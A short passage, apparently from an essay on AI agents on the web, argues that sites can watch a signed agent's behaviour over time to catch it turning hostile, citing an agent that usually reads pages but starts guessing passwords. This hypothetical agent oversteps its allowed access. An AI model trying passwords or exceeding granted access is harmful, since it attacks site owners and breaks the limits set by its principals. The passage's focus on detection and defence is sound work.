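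Behavioural traces may be more useful for noticing that a signed agent has turned hostile than for identifying an unknown one. A website that knows how a signed agent normally behaves can compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. If an agent that usually reads 20 pages and leaves starts trying one password after another, the site can suspend its access at once, without deciding who is responsible. Sometimes the agent will merely have been given an unusual job, and its owner will have to explain.
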